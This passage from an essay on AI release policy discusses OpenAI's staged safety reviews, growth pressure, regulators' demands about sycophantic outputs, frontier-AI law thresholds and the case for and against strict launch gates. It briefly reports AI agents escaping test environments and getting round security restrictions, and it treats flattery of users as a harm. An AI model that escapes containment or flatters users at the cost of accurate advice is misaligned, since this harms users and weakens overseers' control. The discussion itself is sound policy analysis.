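OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's current requirements. A model moves from research to employee use and then to public release, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI accepts that asking for stronger evidence slows releases, and says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

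*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives more detail. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of past work by its coding agents. Before public release, it runs more alignment and safety evaluations and checks whether automated attacks can defeat the safeguards. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage. Neither news report mentions a limit on sycophancy.

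OpenAI's growth target was much more specific. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. There is no public evidence that this goal led OpenAI to release a worse model. But companies tend to prioritize a target with a number and a deadline over a standard that has neither, particularly when the same executives are responsible for both.

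Daily users could be the success metric in a rule like Spotify's, as long as a release that failed a guardrail was stopped no matter how much growth it produced. That condition is easier to enforce if the person who applies the launch gate doesn't report to the head of the product or earn a bonus for growth.

### What outsiders want, and what the law requires

In December 2025, dozens of US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to run safety tests for these outputs before release, publish timelines for detecting and responding to them, and notify users exposed to harmful ones. They also asked the companies to let independent auditors examine models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

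The letter was only a request, but attorneys general enforce state consumer-protection laws, and they warned that the companies might already be breaking some laws.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards outside review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even full access would not give the assessors the power to stop a release if they found a problem.

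Academics made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that better results on the tests where a problem appeared may not show that the company has fixed its cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to write enforceable rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works less well for flattery, which has no agreed test like the ones regulators and carmakers use for brakes.

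Current frontier-AI laws mostly don't cover flattery. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident qualify, such as a model helping someone build weapons or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices meet this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework uses similar thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

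The words "single incident" exclude the typical harm from flattery. If an assistant encouraged 17,000 people to put $60,000 each into a bad lunch business, together they could lose more than $1 billion, but each loss would be a separate incident far below the threshold.

European rules come closer. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but the term there refers to strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is an effect of the system and not its purpose, so it might cover a model that had learned to exploit vulnerable users. Neither rule is likely to cover ordinary undeserved praise.

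Narrower laws cover some of the worst cases. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. States can also sue under more general laws. EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and is seeking a court order requiring safeguards. That case is about containment, and none of these laws sets a rate of sycophancy above which a company can't release a model.

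### The case against strict gates

A blocked release keeps people on the old model, which may be worse in ways the guardrail doesn't measure. Suppose a candidate model makes one fewer serious medical error per 100,000 replies but narrowly fails the sycophancy test. If the assistant writes a billion replies a day, each day of delay means 10,000 more serious errors. The extra flattery might affect far more replies, but much of it would be harmless compliments.

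This argument supports weighting faults by severity and keeping a quick route for urgent fixes. But nearly every new model has some advantage, so having one is a poor reason to waive the gate. The team can often release the medical improvement separately by adding it to the old model.

A strict gate can also block harmless changes. With five guardrails at 80% power, it would block two out of three of them, and managers who see that happen will start to overrule it. A gate that is regularly overruled offers less protection than a looser one that managers follow. A team should therefore let only a few guardrails block a release, give those guardrails enough data, and use other measures to prompt an investigation.

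The hardest objection to answer is that a gate lets a company's taste override what users choose. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's personality that the company restored it for paying users within days. Some of them knew it was effusive and liked it that way. A small group of testers who prefer restraint has no obvious right to decide how friendly everyone's assistant should be.

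The objection is stronger for tone than for substance. Users can see that an assistant is warm and decide whether they like it, but a founder who never saw a break-even calculation can't make an informed choice to do without one. Guardrails should therefore leave warmth to the user and measure whether the assistant points out a plan's fatal flaw and gives the same verdict regardless of who wrote the plan. If the company offers several personalities, each has to pass the same tests.
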